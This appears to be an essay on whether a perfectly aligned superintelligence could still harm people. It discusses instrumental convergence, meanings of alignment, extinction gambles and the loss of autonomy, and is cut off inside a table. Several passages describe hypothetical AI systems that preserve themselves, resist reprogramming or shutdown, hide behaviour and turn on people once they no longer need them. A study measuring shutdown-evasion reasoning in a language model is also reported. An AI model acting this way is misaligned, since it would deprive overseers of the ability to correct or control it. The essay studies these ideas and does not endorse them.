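# Would a perfectly aligned superintelligence still endanger human flourishing?

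## The extinction argument and what alignment is supposed to fix

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. Most writing about its dangers concerns misalignment, in which the system pursues something other than what people want. AI alignment is the research field that tries to prevent this. Fewer writers ask what would happen if the field succeeded. Some answer that nothing would remain to fear, and that this is true by definition for the strongest meaning of "aligned". Others think that people could still lose control of their own lives, have nothing left to do that matters, or find that a machine had changed their values or kept them from changing. Another worry is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any seizure of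 power.

All of these positions accept an older fear, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity simply by pursuing them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom starts by arguing that human minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains had the same architecture and the same kinds of cell. People judge other minds by human standards and tend to assume that machines would have motives like their own. Bostrom borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who describes old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently assumed that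 the alien would too. Evolution would at least have given the alien some concern with food, injury or offspring, but a machine need not care about any of these. Its only aim could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks that simple goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

The orthogonality thesis is the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at nearly every point.

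A natural objection is that a mind clever enough to outwit humanity would notice that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom replies that by "intelligence" he means only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about what is worth doing and go on counting. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume, though. A strong enough standing desire could override whatever the machine came to believe, or the machine could plan superbly and still lack the faculty that lets people grasp moral facts. Bostrom cites Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about all future pain except pain on Tuesdays. Such a man may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

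Bostrom admits some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal in memory, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which agents are possible. It doesn't establish how likely any particular goal is, or whether designers could install the one they chose.

Bostrom thinks one can predict what a superintelligence would do even if it could want anything, because some means are useful for almost every end. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, of which he lists five.

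Even a machine with no attachment to its own existence has a reason for self-preservation, since an agent that still exists next year can still work on its goal then. It also has a reason to keep its final goals as they are, which is called goal-content integrity. If someone reprograms a paperclip maker to make stamps, the world will contain fewer paperclips, so the paperclip maker has reason to prevent the change. Bostrom considers goal-content integrity more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself from body to body. But he allows that an agent might change its goals on purpose, for instance to win the trust of partners who can inspect them.

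Cognitive enhancement helps because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions. It also has drawbacks, and an agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock for life. The incentive is strongest for an agent that could become the first superintelligence and shape everything that comes after. Technological perfection, the fourth item, means getting more of what one wants from the same inputs.

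Resource acquisition, the last of the five, does most to make the argument frightening. Bostrom argues that even a machine with no rivals and nobody to impress would still have reason to collect more than it needs to run its own mind, because advanced technology can turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup copies and defenses. Acquiring more also becomes easier, since one self-replicating probe would be enough to begin settling the reachable universe. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to build computers that work out better plans for the planet and fortifications to protect it.

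A modest goal does not by itself solve the problem. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it still has a reason to act because it maximizes expected utility, meaning it ranks actions by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. It cannot be certain that it has succeeded, since it may have miscounted or one clip may fall short of the specification. Suppose it is 99.9 percent sure. An inspection that raised this to 99.99 percent would add 0.0009 of the value of complete success, and the agent values nothing else. So it inspects, then perhaps builds a better instrument and inspects again. Each round gains less than the last, but the gain never reaches zero, so the agent has a reason to keep collecting resources if doing so has no downside for it. A designer who wanted to limit the effort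 spent on checking would have to write that limit into the goal separately, because the number 32 limits only the paperclips.

People might obstruct such a machine by switching it off, changing its goals or building a competitor. Their bodies, their farmland and everything else they need to live are also material it could use. It could kill them without malice, and its past good behavior would be weak evidence that they were safe. An agent that wants to compute digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because it needs their power stations. Once it expected to compute more digits without people, Bostrom writes, its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn".

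Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that philosophers had used this kind of reasoning before, usually with happier results. On a common reading, Kant argued that people will sometimes need help whatever their aims are, so everybody has a reason to want a world in which people help one another. But Kant was thinking of beings with limited bodies and minds, and a superintelligence might never need help.

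### Doubts about the argument

Bostrom argues that because certain means would be useful for most goals, most intelligent agents would pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) objects to this step. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow is not trying to become one, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. To predict what a machine will do, we need to know which means it would pursue, and that depends on the time and effort required, the risks and the alternatives.

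Gallow tests it on an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. A function D scores every way the world might go by how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Gallow draws D at random under three conditions: every world has the same expected score, each world's possible scores are spread symmetrically around that average, and the worlds' scores are independent of one another. It follows that for any two acts A and B, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, even if A brings great wealth and B does not. The same holds for any two plans if Sia chooses a complete plan at the outset and sticks to it.

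Gallow does find some tendencies. Sia will lean toward acts that leave less to chance (if the scores follow a bell curve), toward keeping present desires in many decisions, and toward acts that leave more choices for later. But Gallow finds no general lean toward survival, technology or resources, and keeping choices open can even make survival less likely. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if still alive, face the same decision again. Far more of the possible plans begin with Russian roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

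A reader of the draft that Gallow posted as *Instrumental Convergence?* replied that comparing plans in pairs answers the wrong question. Suppose a long list of numbers completely describes a world, and an agent in it has a million moves. An ordinary move changes one number by 0.01. If the agent spends its first move on better technology, every later move can change a number by 0.1, so giving up one move gains it about ten times as much influence overall. Any single plan that begins with technology may be no more likely to win a pairwise comparison than any single plan that doesn't. But for nearly every set of desires, the best plan could still begin with technology, which is what Bostrom's argument requires.

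Gallow had answered an earlier form of the objection by noting that more plans begin with a power-seeking move, which favors such moves, but that those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow did not know which effect was stronger. The reader then removed both effects from the example by taking out chance and holding the number of available moves fixed. The result depends heavily on how one draws the desires, though the reader conceded only that it depends a little. If the scores of different histories of the world are independent, as Gallow assumes, then in a world without chance every complete plan is equally likely to be the best, and beginning with technology has no advantage. The reader's reply works if an agent that likes one state of the world also likes similar states. Most of the goals people worry about are like that, including the paperclip goal. So Gallow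 seems to have shown that rationality alone, without assumptions about desires, cannot produce convergence, but for recognizable kinds of goals the case for convergence is better than those results suggest.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a similarly mixed verdict with a different argument. Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. Survival roughly fits this description, since a living agent can always do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died.

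But most real choices involve trade-offs, and then it may be impossible to rank the options by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out one outcome, with equal chances for the other nine. Another lets it raise one outcome to a 25 percent chance, with equal chances for the rest. An agent that likes everything except one disaster will want to rule out the disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome will prefer the 25 percent chance, because ruling out another outcome would give it only about 11 percent. We can't tell which position an agent would consider more powerful without knowing what it wants. Tarsney finds that this difficulty shrinks when near-absolute power is available, because almost any agent would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, unless getting it requires a very large sacrifice or the agent's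 prospects are already good. The thesis therefore predicts little about machines with many rivals and rather more about a single machine far ahead of everyone else, which is the case Bostrom mainly had in mind.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that power is useful but asks how far an agent would go to get it, and at whose expense. Thorstad finds money useful too, but would not rob a bank even if escape were guaranteed, out of regard for other people and for the law. The extinction argument requires that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks its leading defenses do not establish this. A small error in a machine's goals would not be enough, since a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but do no harm. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related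 point about nation-states, which seek power but do not always obliterate their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the people in other countries.

Thorstad bases part of his case on a chatbot's answer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumors to test its drugs. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because the model is now old and a decent answer in conversation reveals little about how a system would act if it had the means to carry out such a plan.

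Thorstad is more persuasive on the mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of models, most ways of rearranging rewards among outcomes favor keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. But we can't learn which value system training will produce by counting the possible ones. Although someone who helps an old woman across the road could, mathematically, have had the opposite values and robbed her, that doesn't show she was ever in danger of being robbed.

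If Thorstad is right, a machine would need only a moderate regard for people to leave them in charge of their future, so alignment researchers could succeed with a much wider range of machine values. That would lower the probability of Bostrom's catastrophe, but a machine with no regard for people would be just as dangerous.

Another criticism, from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that orthogonality does not apply to large language models, because they learn human values along with human knowledge from human text. Strictly speaking, the thesis still holds, because it is about which agents could exist, not which ones a given method tends to produce. Bostrom himself listed inheritance from a human template as one way to predict a machine's motives, though he was thinking of computer emulations of human brains. But because a system trained on human writing is not a mind picked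 at random from all possible ones, its training does affect how likely it is to have goals unlike ours.

However, later training can shift what a model picked up from text. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested one small language model at several stages after its initial training, using the same 76 tasks each time, on themes such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behavior. After the model had learned from example answers, 25 percent of its responses contained reasoning of the kind Bostrom describes. The model then went through reinforcement learning, in which it earned rewards for answers that a program can check. The figure rose to 46 percent early in this stage and fell to 12 percent by the end. These percentages are rough, because the two other AI models that judged the responses agreed with each other only about 69 percent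 of the time. The test also detects only written reasoning, which need not reflect a goal. Still, the rise and fall are evidence against the simple views that reward training makes models steadily more power-seeking or that human text makes them permanently safe.

Gallow comes closest to agreeing with Bostrom on goal-content integrity, but even that is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. A superintelligence that was indifferent to changes in its goals would be easier to correct, so its designers' mistakes would be less likely to be permanent.

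### Why an aligned system would gather resources too

The critics disagree with Bostrom about how probable a dangerous superintelligence is, but their dispute doesn't settle what a well-meaning one would do. Bostrom writes in his paper that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, although one that values only digits of pi would probably be easier to build.

The reasoning about means also applies to the well-meaning system. If its final goal is that people live well, it can do more for them by continuing to run, understanding more, and having better technology and more energy. To end malaria, for example, it will seek laboratories. Thorstad notes that an agent that seeks power in Turner's sense may be trying to put itself in the best position to benefit humanity, or to save the whales. Gathering resources or power is therefore not enough to show either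 that a system has bad goals or that it is safe.

Alignment changes how people figure in a superintelligence's plans. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi would treat a city as a supply of matter and a possible source of trouble, and its inhabitants would matter only for what they could contribute to the calculation. If the machine's goal were instead for people to live well, taking the city apart to build computers would defeat that goal, so it would build around the city, ask permission, or use material from an asteroid.

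Tarsney uses an example to show that one party's power need not reduce another's. A group of friends is ordering pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, and they are all so deferential that if any one of them proposed different toppings, the others would agree. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza without taking any away from the rest. People compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. A machine that wanted what people want would therefore not compete with them for resources, at least to the extent that people agree among themselves.

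The machine's final goals must give people enough weight, not merely include them. A system might value both human lives and paperclips, and if it valued paperclips without any upper limit, enough of them would outweigh everybody. Thorstad calls this rapid swamping. The goals must also cover enough of what matters about people. Russell's cancer machine has a goal entirely about human health, but it does something monstrous because that goal leaves out everything else its patients care about. Goal-content integrity makes such omissions worse, because a system with good final goals has a reason to protect them, even from the people who built it. Whether this is desirable depends on how good the goals are.

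Gathering resources therefore gives an aligned machine no motive to kill or dispossess anyone, provided that its goals give people enough weight and describe their interests correctly. Researchers use "aligned" to mean several different relations between a machine and people's interests.

### Three meanings of "aligned"

Intent alignment is the least demanding of them. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a system as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns the system's motive, not its knowledge or skill. If a machine goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned. An aligned machine in this sense can also misread instructions, miss side effects, make moral errors, or even build an unaligned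 machine by accident. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano contrasted intent alignment with a system that works at cross purposes to humanity, such as one that pursues paperclips when people want to flourish.

Alignment with present preferences is stricter in one respect, because the system has to satisfy the wants people have now. The apples therefore count as a failure. The system doesn't correct those wants, including any that come from ignorance, habit or temporary distress.

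Writers who speak of perfect alignment in the strongest sense mean ideal-value alignment, in which the system pursues what people would value after full information and good reflection. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, on which a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. "Extrapolated" refers to working out these wishes from people's present ones, and "coherent" to the hope that different people's wishes would then agree well enough to act on.

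The differences show up in ordinary requests, such as when a schoolteacher who works late most evenings tells her machine, "Make my life easier."

An intent-aligned system tries to find out what she means and do it. It might notice the pile of essays on her desk, conclude that grading is the problem, and grade them. If she was really thinking of her father, whom she drives to the hospital three times a week, the system has failed to help but is still aligned. Christiano expects an aligned system to decide whether to ask her first by weighing how much the choice matters to her, how sure it is of its guess, and how annoying the question would be, though it can misjudge this too.

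A system aligned with her present preferences does not make the mistake about her father. It arranges the driving. It also takes over the essays, because she does want to be rid of them, along with the lesson planning and the phone calls to parents that she dreads. She is pleased with all of these changes. By the spring she no longer knows which of her pupils can write a paragraph, but she had no preference about that when she spoke.

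A system with ideal-value alignment acts on what the teacher would want if she could see the whole coming year and had thought it through. She might discover that she hates the forms and the late hours, and that reading essays is how she gets to know her pupils. The system would then handle the forms and the hospital trips and leave her some of the essays, though she might be annoyed with it in the meantime. Or she might decide on reflection that she never liked teaching. The system has to predict which conclusion she would reach, and she has no simple way to check the prediction because she hasn't done that thinking herself.

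A machine that kills everyone to make paperclips is misaligned under all of these definitions, but the definitions permit different things. Intent alignment allows honest mistakes and any harm the operator wants, whether to the operator or to someone else. Under alignment with present preferences, people can get exactly what they ask for and be worse off. Ideal-value alignment excludes both problems by definition, but it relies on a forecast of human judgment rather than a judgment anyone has actually made. Groups add a further difficulty because the teacher, her pupils and their parents may each want something different from her evenings, possibly even after reflection.

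Whether the teacher is better off depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers usually sort the answers into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of suffering ultimately matter, so an easier year is a better one if she feels better throughout. Desire theorists hold that a life goes better the more the person gets what they want. Many of them count only the desires a person would keep if well informed, which brings them close to ideal-value alignment. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, usually including knowledge, achievement and friendship, are good for a person whether or not they are pleasant or wanted. "Flourishing" means living well as a whole, and on many accounts it includes using one's abilities as well as feeling good. The three families often agree in practice, since people tend to enjoy and want the things on the lists. They disagree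 when a machine can supply the pleasure and satisfy the desire while doing all the work itself. A hedonist can then find nothing missing from the teacher's year, while someone who thinks achievement is good in itself will object that she contributed very little to her pupils' learning to write.

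## The view that perfect alignment leaves nothing to fear

If "aligned" means ideal-value alignment, there is a short argument that an aligned superintelligence cannot endanger human flourishing. Let V be a function that scores every possible future by how good it would seem to people who were fully informed and had reflected carefully. The superintelligence takes the course of action with the highest expected score.

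If people would, on reflection, care about running their own lives, making an effort and being good at things, then V gives weight to autonomy, effort and skill, and the system will sacrifice them only for something that scores higher. For example, the schoolteacher who wants an easier life might gain 10 points in free time from having all her grading done, but lose 15 in knowledge of her pupils. If she handed over only the routine exercises, she might gain 6 and lose 2. The system would then grade the exercises and leave the essays to her.

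Anyone who predicts that an aligned machine would make people helpless therefore faces a dilemma. If people would regret their helplessness on reflection, V already counts it as a harm. If they wouldn't, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, at least for someone who thinks a person's good depends on that person's considered judgment.

The argument also relies on the superintelligence's foresight. If a philosopher can foresee a harm well enough to warn about it, a superintelligence should foresee it too, probably sooner and in more detail. It would also notice a slow decline, because V scores whole futures rather than individual acts of help. Since the system can always choose to help less, or not at all, the course it picks can't have a lower expected score than leaving people alone.

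This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because it covers only what the system does once it exists. People may live differently if they know a machine could rescue them at any moment, even if it never intervenes. The system could therefore act as well as possible in a situation that its arrival had made worse.

### Soares and Yudkowsky

Many people who expect superintelligence think that outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this view and argues against it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, has given numerical estimates for the optimistic part of the view, that things would go well if alignment succeeded.

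In 2022 Soares sorted possible futures into seven classes. The best is "strong utopia", which realizes at least 95 percent of the future's potential value, and the worst is about as bad as physics allows. Soares thinks a strong utopia would be practically certain if people solved every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. If humanity somehow never built superintelligence and never lost its future to aliens, Soares's rough odds imply only about a 14 percent chance of strong utopia and a 68 percent chance of a weaker utopia, in which people do very well but miss more than 5 percent of what was possible. On these numbers, never building superintelligence would be a great loss.

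Soares's claim about utopia applies only if alignment succeeds, and Soares expects AI built with anything like present methods to turn the reachable universe into a wasteland. If alignment does succeed, Soares finds it plausible that the system would set up some guardrails and then pass many of the choices about the future back to people.

Yudkowsky (2008) presents a similar picture in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf, and that people are happier when they steer their own lives. When he tries to imagine a beneficial superintelligence, it sets up a world with better rules, then starts "fading into the background, silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanishes once nobody needs it.

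But Yudkowsky thinks that programmers must not write this preference for steering our own lives into the machine. They should build a system that works out what the whole species would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the state in which people have adjusted their principles and their particular judgments until the two fit together. If people really do want to steer their own lives, a correctly built system will discover that wish and respect it. But if humanity decided on reflection that it would rather have a machine look after it, a correctly built system would do so, whatever Yudkowsky himself would have preferred.

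### What the definition settles

Soares invited readers to put their own probabilities on these scenarios, and one complained that the question amounted to asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that creates good outcomes. The reply conceded most of this. Nearly everybody should agree, according to the reply, that the outcome would be about as good as possible, and any disagreement would mostly come from what people meant by words like "ideally", "good" and "problems", but the question was still worth asking as a baseline for the others.

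That seems right, and a claim that is true by definition can still help us spot bad arguments. Someone who fears that an aligned superintelligence would ruin people's lives because it didn't realize they would mind is imagining a machine that either isn't aligned in this sense or isn't superintelligent. But real machines may not fit this definition so neatly. A system that had only just become smarter than people might be far better at carrying out plans than at judging whether the results would be good for anyone.

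The definition also leaves open whether anyone could build a system that maximizes V, and even the people who hope for one are doubtful. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a machine that does what people mean, or what they would mean if they were wiser. Its designers would only have to point the machine at humanity and at what humanity is trying to do, rather than list every human desire and give each a weight. The supplement treats this as possible in principle but as a pipe dream for systems that developers grow by training and do not understand. It considers it more important in practice that a machine lets people correct it after they discover a mistake.

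If somebody built such a system, people might not recognize it. A medieval European who could read the correct V might have found that it gave a gay couple's happiness the same weight as anyone else's, and would probably have concluded that the machine was broken. A machine persuasive enough to change this person's mind could also mislead them.

The difficulty grows when the machine has options that people cannot understand at all. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants once aligned humans with their interests, and tells the story through short memoirs by the humans. In one memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognize. When a deadly fungus spreads, they lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another, the humans do whatever the ants would want if they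 could understand what humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Nobody can explain this to the ants, so they can't confirm it.

People would have the same choice with a superintelligence. They could allow only actions they understood, which would let them check its work but deprive them of much of its benefit. Or they could let it act on their extrapolated wishes, but they would have to rely on its judgment of what those wishes were.

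Conitzer also doubts that the Council's question always has an answer. An ant that understood relativity would be so unlike other ants that its wishes might tell us little about what ants want. The analogy may be too pessimistic, since people have language and can learn a great deal. Conitzer allows that a superintelligence might be only somewhat beyond us, but sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important.

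Moral realism holds that there are facts about right and wrong whatever anyone thinks. If so, a superintelligence would be more likely than we are to discover them, and it could use them where human concepts run out. But those facts might not favor humanity. Conitzer asks whether people would accept the result if the right thing to do were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. A function that is correct in the realist's sense could be quite different from one that represents what people would value on reflection, and only the second supports the argument that aligned machines are safe for people.

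Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. The term comes from computer science, where researchers often settle for a method that works reasonably well when a problem seems intractable. That may be sensible here too, but such a method would only approximate V, so the alignment would not be perfect.

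### Five gaps

Suppose that these difficulties have answers, and a system that maximizes V, or something very close to it, starts work. People could still lose something they value in at least five ways:

1. The system gives it up for something that scores higher.
2. V leaves it out.
3. The system changes what people value, and so changes V.
4. Different people's reflections lead to different functions, so there is more than one V.
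5. The system takes a risk that is worth taking and has bad luck.

A perfectly aligned system can still make trade-offs. For example, surgeons might hand their operations over to machines that save one more patient in every hundred, and within a generation no human could operate. If V gives weight to both lives and skills, it may well favor the patients, and most surgeons would probably agree, even though they would have lost something. "Nothing to fear" can then only mean that no loss was worth preventing, given the benefits that would have been given up, which is less comforting to the people who bear the loss. If V simply adds up everyone's good, a thousand people who each gain one point outweigh one person who loses 900. A concern for fairness inside V would make such exchanges rarer, but to exclude them completely, the system would have to give every person a veto, and then it could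 hardly do anything.

A defender can rightly answer that a function with something missing was never the correct V, but it still matters how bad a small omission would be. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty, which repeats the same "best" day forever. The supplement doesn't present this as likely, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost surely stop the machine before they had finished. Still, the example shows that a machine with 95 percent of human values could produce a future much less than 95 percent as good.

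A less fanciful case comes from population ethics, which asks how the number of people and the quality of their lives combine to make a future better or worse. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* points out that the best future differs radically between rival theories. Compare a world of 100 trillion people whose lives each have a welfare of 1 with a world of 10 billion people at 100. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, so the large world scores 100 trillion and the small one 1 trillion. A critical-level view first subtracts a threshold from each person's welfare. If the threshold is 2, the small world scores 980 billion and the large one minus 100 trillion. A system with the wrong theory could create a world where every life was worth living and still, by the standard of the right theory, miss nearly everything that mattered or do great harm.

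Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching a near-best future to sailing for an uninhabited island. It defines a near-best future as one with at least 90 percent of the value of the best feasible future, a slightly lower threshold than Soares's 95 percent. The voyage is easier if the island is large and close, if the ship navigates well, or if the expedition can make many attempts. Perfect alignment corresponds to perfect navigation, which would find an island of any size. If alignment is slightly imperfect, the size of the island, meaning the range of futures that count as near-best, matters a great deal. The example from population ethics suggests that this range may be small.

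The system could also raise its score by changing the people whose judgments V represents, for instance by persuading them to be content with less. To rule this out, designers would have to decide whether to count the reflection of people as they were before the machine arrived or as they later became. They can't use V to decide, because V isn't defined until they have chosen.

Different people may also reach different conclusions. Even after full reflection, one person might want wild nature left alone, while another might want to end the hunger and disease that wild animals suffer. Some defenders expect such differences to matter little, because a superintelligence could produce enough resources to soon meet everyone's private wishes. That would settle disputes over how resources are divided. But giving each side its own planet would not satisfy a person who objects to animal suffering,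 because they object to it wherever it happens.

Yudkowsky proposes looking for whatever has the most coherent support across humanity. The economist Robin Hanson replied that even a love for the result of some fair procedure is still the designer's own love, and that many people would regard the attempt to hand them over to it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who offers to divide a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie, even though both act on their own values. This is a good defense of the designer's motives, but it doesn't show that there is only one fair way to combine conflicting ideals. People whose ideals lose out under the chosen rule will live in a future optimized according to someone else's ideals.

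### The aligned gambler

Bad luck is harder to rule out by definition than a faulty V. Suppose the future is currently worth 100 points and the system can take a gamble with a 99 percent chance of making it 5 percent better and a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction, which scores zero. The gamble's expected score is 0.99 × 105 = 103.95. Declining gives 100 for certain, so the system accepts.

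If similar gambles keep turning up, and each success adds another 5 percent, it accepts those as well:

| Gambles taken | Chance that humanity survives | Score if it survives | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 105 | 104 |
| 10 | 90% | 163 | 147 |
| 50 | 61% | 1,147 | 694 |
| 100 | 37% | 13,150 | 4,813 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 3.9 trillion | 26 billion |

The expected score grows without limit while the chance that anyone survives shrinks toward zero. The system would choose the bottom row of the table even after calculating every row in advance. This result depends on how the gains grow. If each success added a flat 5 points, the system would stop after 79 successes, because the expected loss from another gamble would then equal the expected gain. Humanity would have about a 45 percent chance of surviving that long.

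A natural reply is that the correct V would score extinction below zero. If extinction scored below minus 395, the system would refuse the first gamble. It would still accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction for the same 5 percent gain, unless extinction scored below about minus 5 million. This may be reasonable, since people accept tiny risks for large benefits. But a system that refuses one gamble because of the penalty for extinction will still accept another with better odds or a larger prize, and enough of those gambles add up to a serious danger.

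One could instead make the system cautious about scores in general. Economists often do this by having an agent maximize the expected value of a function that flattens out, so each extra point matters less than the last. The square root is a common choice, but it isn't nearly cautious enough here. The square root of 100 is 10, while the gamble's expected square root is 0.99 times the square root of 105, or about 10.14, so the system would still take the gamble. A logarithm is too cautious. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the system would refuse any option with a chance of extinction, however small. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some such chance, so the system couldn't choose among them.

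Many attitudes to risk lie between these extremes, and it isn't clear whose the system should adopt. We usually think skiers may risk their own lives for the sport, but a gamble with extinction also risks the lives of people who would refuse it. An average of everyone's attitudes would expose cautious people to risks they reject. If the most cautious person set the limit, humanity might have to forgo cures and inventions that almost everyone wants. Ideal-value alignment directs the system to the attitude people would have after reflection, but reflection may not produce agreement, because two people who know all the same facts and reason without mistakes may still differ in how much risk they accept.

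If the system does find the right attitude to risk, it will take only the risks that people ought to want it to take, but some of those may still go badly. A defender can fairly point out that life without a superintelligence also carries risks, such as pandemics and wars, so a certain 100 points was never available. The 37 percent is therefore not by itself a reason to avoid building the machine, but it is a reason not to assume that people will be all right just because the system chose correctly.

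### What developers aim at in practice

Some critics accept the argument for ideal-value alignment but reply that hardly anyone is trying to achieve it. In 2023, they pointed out that alignment work on leading systems mostly meant training them to carry out users' tasks in ways people liked and to refuse some harmful requests, which is close to intent alignment.

Part of the reason is that anyone can write an example of a good email or say which of two poems is better, and a developer can train a model on thousands of such judgments. There is no comparable set of examples for creating a just society. Companies also want machines that do the tasks they need done, so they have a commercial reason to pay for this kind of alignment and much less reason to pay for the ideal kind. This commercial argument also applies to models stronger than GPT-4.

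Machines that do what their users ask could leave large problems unsolved because few users ask about them. The critics' examples include wild animal suffering, which settlers might spread to other planets, and the treatment of digital minds, if some turn out to have feelings. Today's moral beliefs may also contain serious errors that nobody has noticed. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then reflect for a long time before doing anything irreversible, such as settling space. The critics saw no sign that influential companies or governments were discussing such a pause.

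None of this contradicts Soares, who was describing what would follow if people aimed a superintelligence at their ideals. Some who share his hopes add that a merely obedient superintelligence would be enough to begin with, since its operators could ask it how to build one with ideal values. That would work if the operators wanted to know and were willing to act on an answer that might require them to give up their profits or most cherished beliefs. An intent-aligned system leaves that decision to its operators, who could just as easily ask it to increase their market share.

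## The view that too much help takes away control of one's own life

A system could do everything people want and still leave them with less control over their lives. There are two easily confused arguments for this view. The causal argument is that if a helper secures a result whatever a person does, that person's choices no longer affect that result. The argument from power is that a helper that could overrule people at will is their master, even if it never overrules anyone. The causal argument applies mainly to systems that do what users ask or satisfy their present preferences, while the argument from power is meant to hold even for ideal-value alignment.

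### Help that settles the outcome

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Free to Optimize* presents the causal argument. People steer their futures by foreseeing some of the consequences of their actions. A helper steers the same future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers leave the person plenty to do, because they can't foresee or control enough to use up every opportunity the person might have taken alone, but a superintelligence might leave nothing. Yudkowsky thinks its help could go wrong by being so strong that good results no longer depended on the person's choices, or by being trusted so much that the person stopped trying.

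Suppose a very powerful machine has the goal of making sure you have at least $1,000,000. It studies you and your circumstances, predicts that you will earn $999,750 if left alone, and gives you $250. You then earn the $999,750. How much of the million is your own doing?

Your work made no difference to the total, even though you earned 99.975 percent of the million and the machine added only the rest. If you had been going to do nothing, the machine would have predicted that too and given you the whole million.

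One can object that the machine gave you $250 and left, so if you had stopped working then, you would have had only $250. Yudkowsky's answer draws on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor shows you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, which contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected you to take the closed box alone. Some people, including Yudkowsky, would take just the closed box. They reason that the predictor was forecasting their decision, so if they decided to take both boxes, the closed one would be empty. Someone who reasons this way about the $250 will say that if they had decided not to work, the machine would have predicted it and given them the million. People who would take both boxes, because the money is already in place, should say that the total did depend on the work. If the machine stays to correct its mistakes and would top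 up your account after you stopped working, the total doesn't depend on your work on either way of reasoning.

Now compare a machine that gives everyone a flat $1,000,000 and lets them add whatever they earn. Assuming the gifts don't change how much people earn, the two policies work out like this:

| You earn | Top-up gift | Total with top-up | Flat gift | Total with flat gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
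| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,200,000 |

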